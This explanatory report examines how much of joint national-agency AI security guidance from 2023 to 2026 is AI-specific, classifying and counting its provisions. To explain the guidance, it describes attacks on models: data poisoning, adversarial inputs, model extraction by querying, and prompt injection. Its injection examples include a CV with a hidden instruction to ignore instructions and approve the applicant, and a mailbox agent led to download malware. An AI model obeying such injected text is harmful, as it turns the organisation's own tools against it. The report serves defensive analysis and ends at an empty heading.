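# How much of national agency AI security guidance is specific to AI

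## The guidance documents and how to tell AI-specific advice from ordinary security advice

National cybersecurity agencies are government bodies that advise companies, public offices and operators of essential services on defending their computers. Since November 2023, agencies from several countries have together published non-binding advice on artificial intelligence (AI) security, referred to here as joint guidance. It is mainly about protecting AI models from outsiders who might steal them, corrupt them or turn them against their owners. A provision is any separately stated recommendation in joint guidance, whether a heading or a bullet.

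Critics say most of the guidance repeats ordinary IT security advice in AI vocabulary. AppleInsider, in *New multi-national AI security guidelines are toothless and weak*, described "common sense recommendations" without firm action points, and the security company Duo's news site found typical advice on secure development with some AI-specific additions. The agencies accept the overlap but draw a different conclusion. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, six of them call AI systems "fundamentally IT systems" and conclude that established security practice is the right place to start.

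AppleInsider's sentence contains two complaints that are easy to confuse. Whether a provision is specific to AI is a separate question from whether anyone could act on it. "Install the security update" is ordinary advice that is easy to carry out, while advice that applies only to AI can leave a competent engineer with no idea what to do.

### The documents

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) led the first of the four main documents, *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. Claire W described it as the work of 23 agencies in the NCSC blog post *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*. In the guidelines, "AI" means all types of machine learning, and CISA stressed at the launch that the advice covers more than the most advanced models.

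The US National Security Agency (NSA) led the next two. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), written by seven agencies, expands the 2023 text's guidance on deployment and operation. Its intended readers are defence contractors and the owners of national security systems. *AI Data Security* (2025) covers the data used to train and run models. The 2026 Australian document covers agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions through tools without a person approving each step.

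| Document | Published | Lead agency | Main audience | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Guidelines for secure AI system development* | 27 November 2023 | NCSC (UK), with CISA | Providers of AI systems | 19 |
| *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | 15 April 2024 | NSA (US) | Organisations running AI systems that someone else built | 11 |
| *AI Data Security* | 22 May 2025 | NSA (US) | Organisations using AI in daily operations | 22 |
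| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | May 2026 | Australian Signals Directorate | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | 28 |

### Ordinary security hygiene

Security staff use the word "hygiene" for the routine measures that protect any computer system, whatever it does. Access control, which comes first on most lists, determines who may open, change or run something. Its guiding rule is least privilege, which means that each user or program gets only the access its task requires. Hygiene also includes multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity so that a stolen password is not enough to get in. Patching means installing a supplier's fixes before attackers exploit the flaws. Logging means recording who did what, preferably where an intruder cannot erase the record, so that defenders can notice a break-in and later reconstruct it.

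Most software consists largely of other people's components, so organisations use supply-chain checks to find out where each component came from, whether anyone has altered it and whether it has known flaws. Backups are spare copies, and they help against an attacker only if the attacker cannot reach them too. An incident response plan sets out who disconnects which machine, who restores what and who tells the customers, and teams should rehearse it.

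Ordinary security advice covers most of the ways attackers get in. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, the NCSC's annual report for the year to August 2026 traced 88% of incidents at large organisations to four routes: flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts and flaws in remote services. The advice hardly changes when attackers use AI. According to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), CISA's advice against intruders who automate their work with AI agents consists of patching, multifactor authentication, least privilege, divided networks, central logs and a practised response plan. That advice deals with attacks that use AI, but it doesn't cover what an organisation should do when an AI system is the target.

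### Attacks on models, their data and their instructions

A programmer writes the rules for ordinary software, but a machine-learning model learns its rules from examples. Training adjusts a large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model's outputs fit the data. The resulting behaviour is hard to work out from the weights. This makes the model vulnerable to kinds of attack that don't apply to ordinary software such as a payroll program.

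An adversarial input is one crafted to make a trained model give a wrong or harmful output. For example, image classifiers usually shrink every picture to a fixed size before processing it. An attacker who knows the shrinking method can arrange the pixels of a large picture so that a person sees a harmless photograph but the small copy the model receives shows something else. The NCSC means attacks of this kind when it mentions inputs that exploit cropping and resizing.

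Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the training data or user feedback so that the resulting model misbehaves. Many large image collections are lists of web addresses, some of them on domains whose owners have let them lapse. Anyone can buy such a domain and replace the pictures, and whoever downloads the collection afterwards trains on the replacements. NSA and its partners estimate that about $1,000 often buys enough of a dataset to poison it effectively, and that $60 can be enough for the COYO-700M collection.

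Model extraction means reconstructing a model's function or parameters by querying it, without copying its files. The arithmetic is simple for a small model. Suppose a lender scores applicants on ten numbers x₁ to x₁₀ and its service returns the probability p of repayment, which the model computes so that

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w₁₀x₁₀ + b.

The attacker chooses the x's and sees p. The ten weights and the constant b are eleven unknowns, so if the service reports p precisely, the attacker can recover the whole model by making eleven well-chosen queries and solving the resulting linear equations. Copying a larger model takes vastly more queries and usually produces only an approximation. The example also explains the 2023 advice that a system should give "usable outputs without revealing unnecessary levels of detail". An attacker learns far less from "approved" or "refused" alone than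 from a probability to six decimal places.

Stealing a model's weights is cruder. An intruder with an administrator's stolen password can copy the weights from a storage server and run the model elsewhere, without the original training data or computers. This is an ordinary method of theft applied to a new target. NSA and its co-authors single out the weights because the computing, data and research behind them were so expensive.

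Prompt injection is text that a large language model treats as an instruction although its operator did not intend it as one. This can happen because the model takes instructions in plain language and receives them in the same stretch of text as the material it works on, with nothing in the format that reliably separates the two. The injection is indirect when the text arrives inside retrieved content, such as a web page or a message. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that monitors a mailbox, follows instructions addressed to it in a phishing email, and downloads malware.

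### Two tests

The first test is to replace "AI system" or "model" in a provision with "software system". The provision is conventional if the advice still means the same thing and ordinary security standards already include it. An adapted provision applies a familiar control to a new asset or failure, so that carrying it out differs from ordinary practice. An AI-specific provision guards against an attack or failure that exists only because a system learned its behaviour from data or takes instructions in natural language. Such a provision usually stops making sense after the substitution.

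The 2024 text from NSA and its co-authors allows a partial check on the results. Many of its bullets carry the number of the matching item in CISA's Cybersecurity Performance Goals, a minimum set of practices for all organisations. Multifactor authentication, network monitoring and firewall rules all have numbers. However, a number doesn't always mean that the advice is purely ordinary security advice. Two-person control over model weights has one, through a general goal on privileged accounts, but it counts as adapted because an organisation has to work out for itself what two-person control means for a file that a running service needs to load.

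Under the second test, a provision is actionable if it names an action, what the action applies to, and a way to check that someone did it.

Whether advice is specific to AI and whether anyone could verify that it was followed are separate questions. The advice "Promote a collaborative culture for all parties involved", from the 2024 document, is conventional, and nobody could verify it. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages twice a month at known times, so a poisoner can insert false edits just before a copy is made, leaving editors too little time to correct them. In 2025, NSA and its partners recommended that collectors of such data randomise the order in which they copy pages. No ordinary standard contains that advice, and an auditor could confirm it from the copying schedule.

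### Three provisions of 2023

Under the heading "Secure your infrastructure", the NCSC and its partners ask providers to apply "good infrastructure security principles" throughout the system's life, with "appropriate" access controls on interfaces, models, data and training pipelines, and "appropriate" separation of sensitive environments. If "models" were changed to "programs", the paragraph could come from a manual for any data centre. The agencies more or less concede this when they add that the advice will help against standard attacks. *UK's NCSC Publishes "The Guidelines for Secure AI System Development"*, in Journal of Cyber Policy, uses this provision as an example of advice that is "pretty basic, but still important". As worded, the provision also fails the second test. It names an action and an object, but "good" and "appropriate" give the reader no way to check whether the action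 has been done properly. A reader can take a check from an ordinary standard, and the 2024 document partly fills the gap by naming phishing-resistant multifactor authentication.

The advice on hashes is more specific. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that, for all practical purposes, changes if even one bit of the file changes. The agencies tell providers to compute and share hashes or signatures of model files and datasets "as soon as the model is trained". This specifies what to do, to which files and when, and anyone who receives a file can check it by computing the hash again and comparing. Software publishers have done this with their downloads for decades, but the control counts as adapted because of what it now covers. Reviewers can't read a changed model weight the way they can read a changed line of source code, so they rely more on comparing hashes. Providers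 must also cover datasets and the intermediate copies of a model that they save during training, which most software teams have no equivalent of.

A matching hash shows only that the file is the one the provider hashed. If someone poisoned the training data beforehand, the poisoned model's hash will still match.

In "Monitor your system's inputs", the agencies ask providers to log what users send to the system and add that this "could include explicit detection of out-of-distribution and/or adversarial inputs". An out-of-distribution input is one unlike anything in the training data. Ordinary software has no training data, so this part of the provision is AI-specific. It is not actionable, because the agencies name no detection method and "could" makes even the attempt optional. A usable check might be to feed in a set of known adversarial inputs, count how many the detector catches, and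 count how many legitimate inputs it flags by mistake. The agencies specify no such test and no acceptable rates. Their reading list includes toolkits for testing models, such as IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, but operators still have to decide for themselves what to run on live traffic.

### Where the tests need judgement

Measuring how much of the guidance is AI-specific requires deciding what counts as one provision. The 2023 text has 17 headed guidelines, and several mix AI-specific and conventional advice. Half of the guideline on inputs, for example, concerns logging, which is close to conventional and easy to verify, and the other half concerns detection, which is neither. Counting by heading may hide the AI-specific half of such a guideline, while counting by bullet gives more weight to a document split into many short items than to one written in paragraphs.

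The line between conventional and adapted advice is also unclear. A strict reader could call the second provision above conventional, because a model file can be hashed like any other file. The classification depends on how much the advice must differ from ordinary security practice to count as adapted.

Classifying a provision by its control can give a different result from classifying it by the attack it addresses. In 2024 NSA and its partners recommended validating and sanitising all input data to reduce the risk of, among other things, prompt injection. Input validation is a standard security control, but prompt injection exists only in systems that follow natural language. It is sensible to classify by control, because that is what an organisation has to carry out, and this provision therefore counts as adapted. Classifying by attack instead would identify more AI-specific advice in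 the same documents.

New vocabulary can make advice seem more or less specific to AI than it is. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* describes later joint guidance that warns of "denial-of-wallet" attacks, in which someone runs up an organisation's bill by making a language model do expensive work. Tokens, the fragments of text by which suppliers charge, are specific to language models, but attackers can also run up bills for other metered services. Cloud customers already set spending alerts against this, so a provision on monitoring token use is adapted at most.

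In the second test, what counts as a check depends partly on the reader. A specialist may fill in a missing method without noticing the gap, while a small firm's IT manager would not know how to proceed. A provision may also be vague because no settled method exists. NSA and its co-authors say that precise methods for filtering poisoned material out of web-scale training data are "currently impractical to prescribe" because researchers are still working on them. That provision fails the test, just as it would if a method had been available and left out.

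## Whether AI needs security advice of its own

The agencies' reason for starting with ordinary advice concerns what AI systems consist of. In a passage headed "AI security as part of cyber security", the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partners argue roughly as follows:

1. AI systems run on software and hardware, operate over networks and interact with other digital services.
2. They therefore face many of the same threats as traditional IT.
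3. Established practices, such as identity management, continuous monitoring and incident response, work against those threats.
4. Organisations should therefore handle AI security within their existing cybersecurity frameworks, and not as a separate discipline.

The first three steps leave little to dispute, but the fourth is easy to misread. A framework here means the procedures an organisation uses to list its risks, decide who is responsible for each and react when something goes wrong. A bank can add prompt injection to its existing list of risks without believing that its existing controls will stop it. The conclusion is about who should handle AI security and through which procedures. Concluding that ordinary controls are enough would require another premise, that AI systems face no serious threats beyond those of other IT.

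CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents* reports the agencies' central message as being that agents don't require "an entirely new security discipline". That is accurate, but the word "entirely" matters, because the agencies also write that agents bring risks that "extend beyond those associated with traditional software", that existing catalogues of threats may miss some attacks unique to agents, and that governance designed for people doesn't always work for agents.

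The agencies also favour a single framework for a practical reason: AI and non-AI risks become harder to tell apart as organisations build AI into their work. In their example of the mailbox agent, the attack starts as prompt injection and ends as an ordinary malware infection. Separate teams for AI and malware might each see only half of the attack.

### Fixing ordinary flaws first

CISA had made a similar case in August 2023. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, Lai and Spring argue that because "AI is a type of software system", AI engineers should design, test, maintain and retire their systems by the practices the wider software community already expects. In their view, AI engineers have avoided these practices and so built up technical debt, which is work that gets harder the longer it is put off. They want AI developers to use programming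 languages that prevent common memory errors, and to list models and data in the inventories of components that software suppliers keep. Two months later, CISA (2023) and its partners extended their secure-by-design principles for software manufacturers to the makers of AI models.

Lai and Spring accept that "AI-specific assurance issues" would still remain, and that adversarial inputs differ in practice from the malformed inputs programmers ordinarily check for. Their main claim is that AI-specific weaknesses matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure. An attacker who wants to change a model's outputs can craft an adversarial input, but can also break into the server and change the outputs there, which attackers already know how to do.

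Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 50% chance of getting in through an ordinary flaw and, independently, a 10% chance of succeeding with a crafted input. The chance that at least one attempt works is 1 − (0.5 × 0.9), or 55%. Making the model immune to crafted inputs would reduce this only to 50%, while fixing the ordinary flaws would reduce it to 10%. On these figures, Lai and Spring are right to put ordinary flaws first, but further work on servers and passwords would not reduce the remaining 10%.

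The order of security priorities can also change with the attacker and the system. Someone outside a company may find it easier to email instructions to the agent that reads its mailbox than to find a flaw in its mail server. A company that rents a model through a supplier's interface may have few servers to secure. It still has to protect its access keys, but much of its remaining risk comes from what the model does with the text it receives.

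The UK NCSC's latest argument for basic security measures, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (November 2026), concerns intruders who use AI agents to find and exploit flaws. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The attacks have become faster, cheaper and more persistent. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, made the same point about long-tolerated vulnerabilities in ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

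This is good evidence that ordinary controls matter more than before, including for AI systems on servers open to the internet, but it isn't evidence about attacks on models. Even the advice on ordinary controls has changed a little. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists eight measures, most of them familiar. One is to place decoys where no legitimate user would go. Security teams have long used decoys as alarms, but decoys can also use up the limited number of attempts an AI agent's operator has paid for.

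### What the 2023 guidelines say is different

Under the heading "Why is AI security different?", the NCSC and its partners say that nobody explicitly programs a model's rules, and that AI systems face new kinds of vulnerability as well as existing ones.

The agencies imply, but don't state, that if data determines what a system does, an attacker can change what it does through data, without altering any code or stealing a password. Controls that protect code and passwords will then miss some attacks. But the agencies weaken the contrast by defining attacks on machine learning to include the exploitation of hardware and supply chains, where other software has weaknesses too. The argument needs an example of an ordinary control failing because of how a model works.

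### Commands and data in a database and in a language model

An NCSC technical director offered such a case in December 2025. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, compares prompt injection with an attack on databases that is nearly thirty years old. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by pasting whatever name a visitor types into a command:

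`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE name = 'Smith'`

The quotation marks tell the database where the name begins and ends. A visitor can type `x' OR '1'='1` as the name, and because this contains quotation marks of its own, the database receives a different command:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE name = 'x' OR '1'='1'`

One always equals one, so the condition holds for every row and the visitor sees everybody's orders. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query, which works in four steps:

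1. The program sends the command with a gap where the name will go: `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE name = ?`
2. The database analyses the command and fixes its structure, which is one comparison in one table.
3. The program supplies the name separately, and the database puts it in the gap as a value.
4. The database looks for a customer whose name is literally `x' OR '1'='1` and finds nobody.

Nothing the visitor types can change the structure fixed in the second step, so the protection covers attacks the programmer never thought of.

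A language model has no equivalent of that step. David C describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements and then gives it the CV. An applicant has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. The recruiter's software joins the request and the CV into one text and splits it into tokens t₁, t₂, …, tₙ. From all of them together the model calculates a probability for each possible next token,

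P(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, t₂, …, tₙ),

and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. At no point does anything fix the recruiter's request before the CV arrives. Every token in the CV can affect the result, including those in the hidden sentence.

Developers can put markers around the CV and train the model to disregard commands between them. David C accepts that such measures make attacks harder. But the markers only label the CV. How reliably the model disregards commands inside them depends on its training, which gives no guarantee for wordings it didn't include. Filters for known phrases have a similar problem, since an attacker can reword a sentence in endless ways.

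David C writes that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection in current language models, though a different design might make this possible. The NCSC had earlier found the comparison with SQL injection more apt. Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) reports that the agency had suggested two years before that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future". David C still sees one similarity. SQL injection peaked around 2010, after websites had adopted databases without protecting them, and he fears that companies are now adopting language models in the same way. Unlike these companies, the websites had a complete fix available.

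### From an AI-specific weakness to a familiar control

David C recommends treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that a less privileged party tricks into misusing them. In ordinary software, a programmer can usually fix this by having the program check the requester's permissions. A language model can't reliably identify whose request it is carrying out, so he advises designers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can.

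This leads him to a rule he credits to an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing a party's text, it should have only that party's privileges. A company wouldn't let a stranger delete its files, so a model reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to delete them either. The rule counts as adapted because it applies least privilege to a new kind of program. It is also actionable, since an auditor can list the tools the model can call while it reads outside mail. David C's advice on monitoring is similar. Attackers usually need several tries to get an injection right, so he suggests logging failed tool calls to catch them early.

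The best argument for separate advice therefore leads mostly to adapted controls. The weakness is specific to AI, but ordinary software can enforce the limits on what the model may do. Employees are arguably confusable deputies too, since people fall for phishing emails. Companies deal with this by limiting what each employee can do alone, and they could treat models the same way. The comparison is useful, but engineers still need the weakness explained before the familiar control makes sense, because an ordinary checklist doesn't include the rule that a model's privileges should depend on whose text it is reading. David C adds that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

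### Repairing code and repairing a model

Software suppliers normally deal with a security flaw by finding it, correcting it and testing the correction. For example, a program that opens uploaded pictures might set aside memory based on the picture size listed in each file, but then copy in however many bytes the file really contains. An attacker can overwrite neighbouring memory by sending a file with more data than its listed size. An engineer traces the problem to the line that copies the bytes, adds a check on the length and confirms that the program now rejects the attacker's file. The engineer can also see from the code that the program will reject every other such file, and the supplier can send the corrected version to customers.

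A model that reads road signs might mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign when someone has put a certain pattern of stickers on it. No single line of code is at fault, because the program multiplies pixel values by weights and adds up the results, as its programmers intended. The mistake comes from many weights acting together, and the same weights give correct answers on other signs. An engineer can collect pictures of signs with stickers, label them correctly and train the model further.

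If the model then reads the original sign correctly, the engineer knows that this pattern no longer works and has some reason to hope that similar ones don't either. Nobody can test every possible picture, because even a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 shades, can take 256¹⁰²⁴ forms, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶. The picture-opening program also has too many possible inputs to test, but its engineer could reason about all of them from one line of code. Engineers generally can't do this with a model's weights. The extra training has also changed weights that the model uses for every other sign, so the model's engineer has to test those signs again.

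Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) reached similar conclusions in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, after a July 2022 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University with a Stanford programme. They write that repairing a model may require expensive retraining, may worsen its normal performance or may not be feasible at all. Where an organisation keeps retraining its model on new data, a weakness may disappear before anyone repairs it, and a defence may stop working just as quickly. It can also be unclear whether a failure is a vulnerability, for example when a face-recognition system fails to recognise someone wearing sunglasses. Musser and colleagues expect organisations to keep using some models with known weaknesses and to put more effort into limiting the damage.

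Fixing a flaw in ordinary code can sometimes require retraining a model too. Musser and colleagues point out that the image-shrinking attack works on most machine-learning libraries because of the libraries' default shrinking method. A programmer can replace that method with a safer one, but a model trained on images shrunk the old way may work badly with the new ones until someone retrains it substantially.

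### Whether existing procedures can cope

Despite these differences, the workshop's participants saw no need for separate procedures. They thought the existing ones were probably broad enough for many AI vulnerabilities. Existing procedures include the process by which researchers report flaws to suppliers before publishing them, and Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a system that gives each publicly known flaw an identifier. Lai and Spring later called for AI engineers to adopt such identifiers. Spring helped organise the workshop, so their agreement with it isn't independent support.

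The conclusion is plausible for identifying and reporting weaknesses. Everyone can use a CVE number to refer to the road-sign problem, but the number doesn't provide a corrected version to install. Without one, the procedure would have to tell users how to limit the damage, and perhaps which uses of the model remain safe enough. Musser and colleagues accept that the existing tools may need such adjustments, and warn organisations against giving the work to existing security teams without more training.

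The workshop also met two months before the term "prompt injection" came into use. Its conclusion can be tested against David C's post, which isn't a reply to the workshop but covers a weakness that the participants had little reason to consider. The conclusion still holds for procedures, because developers can manage and record prompt injection as they do other risks. It offers less support for the view that ordinary advice is sufficient. David C organises his own recommendations around a European Telecommunications Standards Institute standard that sets baseline security requirements specifically for AI.

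In the April 2023 workshop report, Musser and colleagues complained that US government guidance on AI security was vague and named neither specific risks nor suitable countermeasures. They wanted agencies to write concrete minimum standards. The 2023 guidelines, published seven months later, list both CSET and the Stanford programme as contributors.

### Who has already heard the advice

Ordinary security advice can be worth repeating for readers who are new to it. The people who build models are often data scientists, whose training may have covered statistics and programming but little security, and they are unlikely to consult a manual for network administrators. A document with AI in its title may reach them. The 2023 guidelines are addressed mainly to providers of AI systems, but they also list data scientists among their intended readers.

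Two sources give some support to this view of the readers. CSET's *Summary of Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* says that AI developers often don't make the security of their models a priority, and Lai and Spring say much the same about AI engineers. These are experts' judgements, and neither source surveys what data scientists know. Still, it is easy to find ordinary security advice that such a reader could miss. A downloaded model looks like a file of numbers, but in some file formats it can also contain code that runs when someone opens it. The 2023 guidelines tell developers to scan such files, open them in isolation and treat them as untrusted code. A security engineer would take these precautions with any unknown program, but a data scientist may not realise that a model file can contain one.

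Repeating ordinary security advice is justified when readers may not know it, but vague wording is then harder to excuse. The readers who most need a reminder of "good infrastructure security principles" are the least able to tell what the phrase means in practice. The 2023 guidelines link to fuller manuals, which helps readers who have time to follow them. The case for repeating ordinary advice is weaker for the 2024 document on deployment, since the owners of national security systems can be expected to employ security staff.

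Security staff have the opposite gap. They already know about patching and passwords but lack an explanation of how models fail. David C wrote his post for them after noticing that many colleagues with web application experience mistook prompt injection for a form of SQL injection. Someone who makes that mistake may buy a filter and consider the problem solved.

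## A count of the provisions issued from 2023 to 2025

Critics of the joint guidance say that most of it is ordinary advice, a claim that a count can roughly test. Under the first test, 6 of the 17 guidelines with headings in the 2023 document are conventional, 9 are adapted and 2 are AI-specific. All counts of the joint guidance below are this report's own and involve judgement.

### The 2023 guidelines by heading

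A mixed guideline counts as whichever kind most of its sentences and bullets belong to, or as the more AI-specific kind if the numbers are close. A familiar control used against a new attack still counts as adapted.

"Partly" in the third column means at least one piece of the advice is actionable. Advice counts as actionable if its wording makes clear what an inspector would look for, even if the agencies don't spell out a check.

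*The 2023 guidelines by kind (this reference's own count)*

| Guideline | Kind | Actionable | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise staff awareness of threats and risks | Adapted | Partly | Training records |
| Model the threats to your system | Adapted | Partly | A written assessment of threats |
| Design your system for security | Adapted | Partly | Isolation of imported models; a prompt before users send sensitive data outside |
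| Consider security when selecting your AI model | AI-specific | No | Nothing definite |
| Secure your supply chain | Conventional | Partly | Supplier contracts that contain the organisation's usual standards |
| Identify, track and protect your assets | Adapted | Partly | A trial restoration from a known good copy |
| Document your data, models and prompts | Adapted | Yes | Each item on the agencies' list |
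| Manage your technical debt | Conventional | No | Nothing definite |
| Secure your infrastructure | Conventional | No | Nothing definite |
| Protect your model continuously | Adapted | Partly | Hashes of model files and datasets |
| Develop incident management procedures | Conventional | Partly | Offline backups; audit logs free of charge |
| Release AI responsibly | Adapted | No | Nothing definite |
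| Make it easy for users to do the right things | Conventional | Partly | A statement of users' own responsibilities |
| Monitor your system's behaviour | Adapted | No | Nothing definite |
| Monitor your system's inputs | AI-specific | Partly | Logs of inputs |
| Follow a secure by design approach to updates | Adapted | Partly | Automatic updates, switched on by default |
| Collect and share lessons learned | Conventional | Partly | Published consent for researchers to report flaws |

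"Protect your model continuously" is the hardest guideline to classify. The NCSC and its partners ask for controls on the query interface, which would hinder model extraction. But companies already monitor and limit queries to stop outsiders copying a database through a website, so the control is familiar. The guideline on behaviour is hard to classify for the same reason. It covers both intrusions and "natural data drift", in which real-world inputs gradually move away from the training data and the model becomes less accurate. Monitoring is a familiar control, but this kind of drift only affects systems that learn from data. If guidelines were classified by the attack or failure they address instead of by the control, both would count as AI-specific, raising the total in that group from two to four.

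Only the guideline on documentation passes the second test in full. The agencies list what the records should contain, including the sources of training data, intended scope, cryptographic hashes, retention times and review frequency. Eleven other guidelines contain at least one thing an inspector could check, and five contain nothing definite enough to check. The guideline on release could arguably join the eleven, since an inspector could establish that some security evaluation took place, but the agencies ask for an "appropriate and effective" evaluation without defining a pass mark.

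The AI-specific advice does badly on this test. The guideline on choosing a model lists matters that the provider's considerations "will likely include", such as adversarial training (training a model on adversarial inputs with the correct answers attached). A provider could consider and reject everything on the list and still follow the guideline. The guideline on inputs is rated "partly" only because of logging.

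The ordinary parts are often vague too. The word "appropriate" occurs six times in the guideline on design, applied to things such as controls, checks, restrictions and coding environments.

### The 2023 guidelines by sentence and bullet

The guideline on design is one adapted provision when counted by heading, but it contains 14 bullets at the lowest level. Eight are conventional, including secure default settings and least privilege. Five are adapted, including the advice to scan imported model weights and open them in isolation (sandboxing). This is more concrete than most of the advice in the document, but anyone counting only headings would miss it. The only AI-specific bullet concerns guardrails, which limit what a model may output.

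Only three of the 17 guidelines have bullets, so a full recount must also include sentences. The document contains 79 provisions, excluding sentences that only explain. Of these, 41 are conventional (52%), 32 are adapted (41%) and 6 are AI-specific (8%). Four of the six AI-specific provisions come from the guideline on choosing a model.

Most of the advice is ordinary, as the critics say, when sentences and bullets are counted, but not when headings are. Moving just two provisions from conventional to adapted would eliminate the majority by sentence. The small AI-specific share is more stable. Classifying by attack would add about five provisions, such as the advice to check user feedback before training on it, and would raise that share to 14%.

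Much of the disagreement therefore concerns the adapted provisions, which readers can judge differently while accepting the same count. Someone who regards sandboxing a model file as ordinary sandboxing will find 92% of the document ordinary, but a reader who thinks data scientists wouldn't have known to do it may see nearly half of the document as useful AI advice.

### Technical detail left to references

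The agencies keep the 2023 document short partly by sending readers elsewhere for technical detail. In the guideline on threats, they ask providers to assess "the impact of AI-specific threats" without describing any. They instead cite, in a note, an introduction to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of methods and case studies of attacks on machine-learning systems. They refer readers to the NCSC's own *Principles for the security of machine learning* for how a model's architecture affects security, and to a 2016 research paper on model extraction.

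The guidance ends with 13 entries of further reading on AI development and six software projects for testing models. The agencies describe most of the entries in a sentence or two but rarely connect them to particular guidelines. A provider who wants to test a language model against hostile inputs will find two tools that sound suitable, TextAttack and Prompt Bench, but no advice on which tests to run or what result would be good enough.

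References to a catalogue are useful in a field that changes quickly, because the catalogue's maintainers can add an attack without waiting for more than twenty agencies to approve a new text. A reference can also make a vague provision usable. A security team could go through the methods listed in ATLAS, record which ones apply to its system and note a countermeasure for each, and another team could then check the record. But the agencies leave readers to work out this procedure themselves.

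NSA and its partners took a similar approach in their 2024 guidance. They cite ATLAS when they ask organisations to document threats, and the NCSC's principles when they ask for secure deletion. They also ask for alerts for "oracle-style adversarial compromise attempts" but don't explain the phrase, which presumably refers to attackers who query a model repeatedly and use each answer to improve the next attempt. They leave the details to a cited article on a consultancy's website.

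### The deployment and data documents

The 2024 document has 40 provisions, made up of 39 main bullets and one guideline on user training that has no bullets. The 2025 document has 44, made up of ten numbered general practices and 34 labelled mitigations. Its bullets are often several sentences long, so they are only roughly comparable with the 2023 sentences.

*Provisions by kind, 2023 to 2025 (this reference's own count)*

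| Document | Provisions | Conventional | Adapted | AI-specific | AI-specific if classified by attack or failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 guidelines, by heading | 17 | 6 (35%) | 9 (53%) | 2 (12%) | 4 (24%) |
| 2023 guidelines, by sentence and bullet | 79 | 41 (52%) | 32 (41%) | 6 (8%) | 11 (14%) |
| 2024 deployment document | 40 | 24 (60%) | 14 (35%) | 2 (5%) | 7 (18%) |
| 2025 data document | 44 | 13 (30%) | 20 (45%) | 11 (25%) | 31 (70%) |

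The share of provisions specific to AI depends on the subject of the guidance. The 2024 text is mainly for organisations that run someone else's model. They control the servers, accounts and networks, but they didn't choose the training data and may be unable to retrain the model. The text's only two AI-specific provisions concern adversarial testing and alerts for oracle-style attacks.

Sixteen of the 40 provisions carry the number of a CISA goal, which allows a partial check on this classification. Of those 16, 12 are classified as conventional, 4 as adapted and none as AI-specific, as one would expect if the goals describe ordinary security. The lack of a number does not show that a provision is AI-specific, because many conventional provisions have none.

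None of the ten general practices in the 2025 document is specific to AI. They cover measures such as encryption, access control and deletion, which would suit almost any organisation with valuable data. All 11 AI-specific provisions are among the document's 34 mitigations, which NSA and its partners grouped under risks such as data poisoning, statistical bias and drift. If provisions were classified by the attack or failure they address, every mitigation except three on metadata would count as AI-specific, because ordinary software doesn't learn the wrong behaviour from bad training data.

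The general practices are easier to check because the agencies can point to existing standards. For example, they name AES-256 for encryption and FIPS 140-3, a US standard for cryptographic equipment, for storage, and an auditor can look up what each requires. The agencies cite no comparable standard for statistical methods of finding poisoned examples.

Only two of the 11 AI-specific provisions are fully actionable. One is to randomise the order in which collectors copy pages, or to freeze edits until reviewers have seen them. The other is to use an ensemble, meaning several distinct models that decide by consensus. Suppose an operator trains five models on five separate parts of a dataset, and a poisoned website falls into one part. The affected model may give the attacker's answer, but the other four can outvote it. The agencies don't mention that this protection depends on keeping the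 training data separate, since five models trained on the same poisoned website could all fail together.

Other AI-specific provisions name an action but leave out an important quantity. The agencies suggest that developers who collect data from the open web might trust a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on "many different websites", but they don't suggest how many. Requiring more websites makes an attack harder, since the attacker has to control them all, but it also excludes more genuine pictures.

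The agencies also advise adding clean training data to reduce the share of poisoned examples. If 100 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, doubling the dataset with clean ones reduces the poisoned share from 1% to 0.5%. They limit this advice to cases with few poisoned examples and to models still in training. The advice assumes that the poisoned share matters more than the number of poisoned examples, which experiments can test.

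The agencies' rule for telling drift from poisoning is more doubtful. They consider drift more likely if a model's performance changes slowly, and an attack more likely if it changes abruptly and dramatically. But one of their examples of drift is a data supplier switching from miles to kilometres. Every distance from that supplier would suddenly be about 61% higher, and an operator following the rule would suspect an attack. An attacker could also poison the data slowly. The rule may help an operator decide what to investigate first, but it can't establish what happened.

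Many adapted provisions in the same document are easier to follow. For example, curators of datasets made up of web addresses should record a hash of each picture when they list it, and downloaders should discard any picture whose hash no longer matches. This defeats the attack through lapsed domains, but it doesn't protect data gathered directly from the web, because no curator recorded a hash of the original.

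### What NIST added to a software standard

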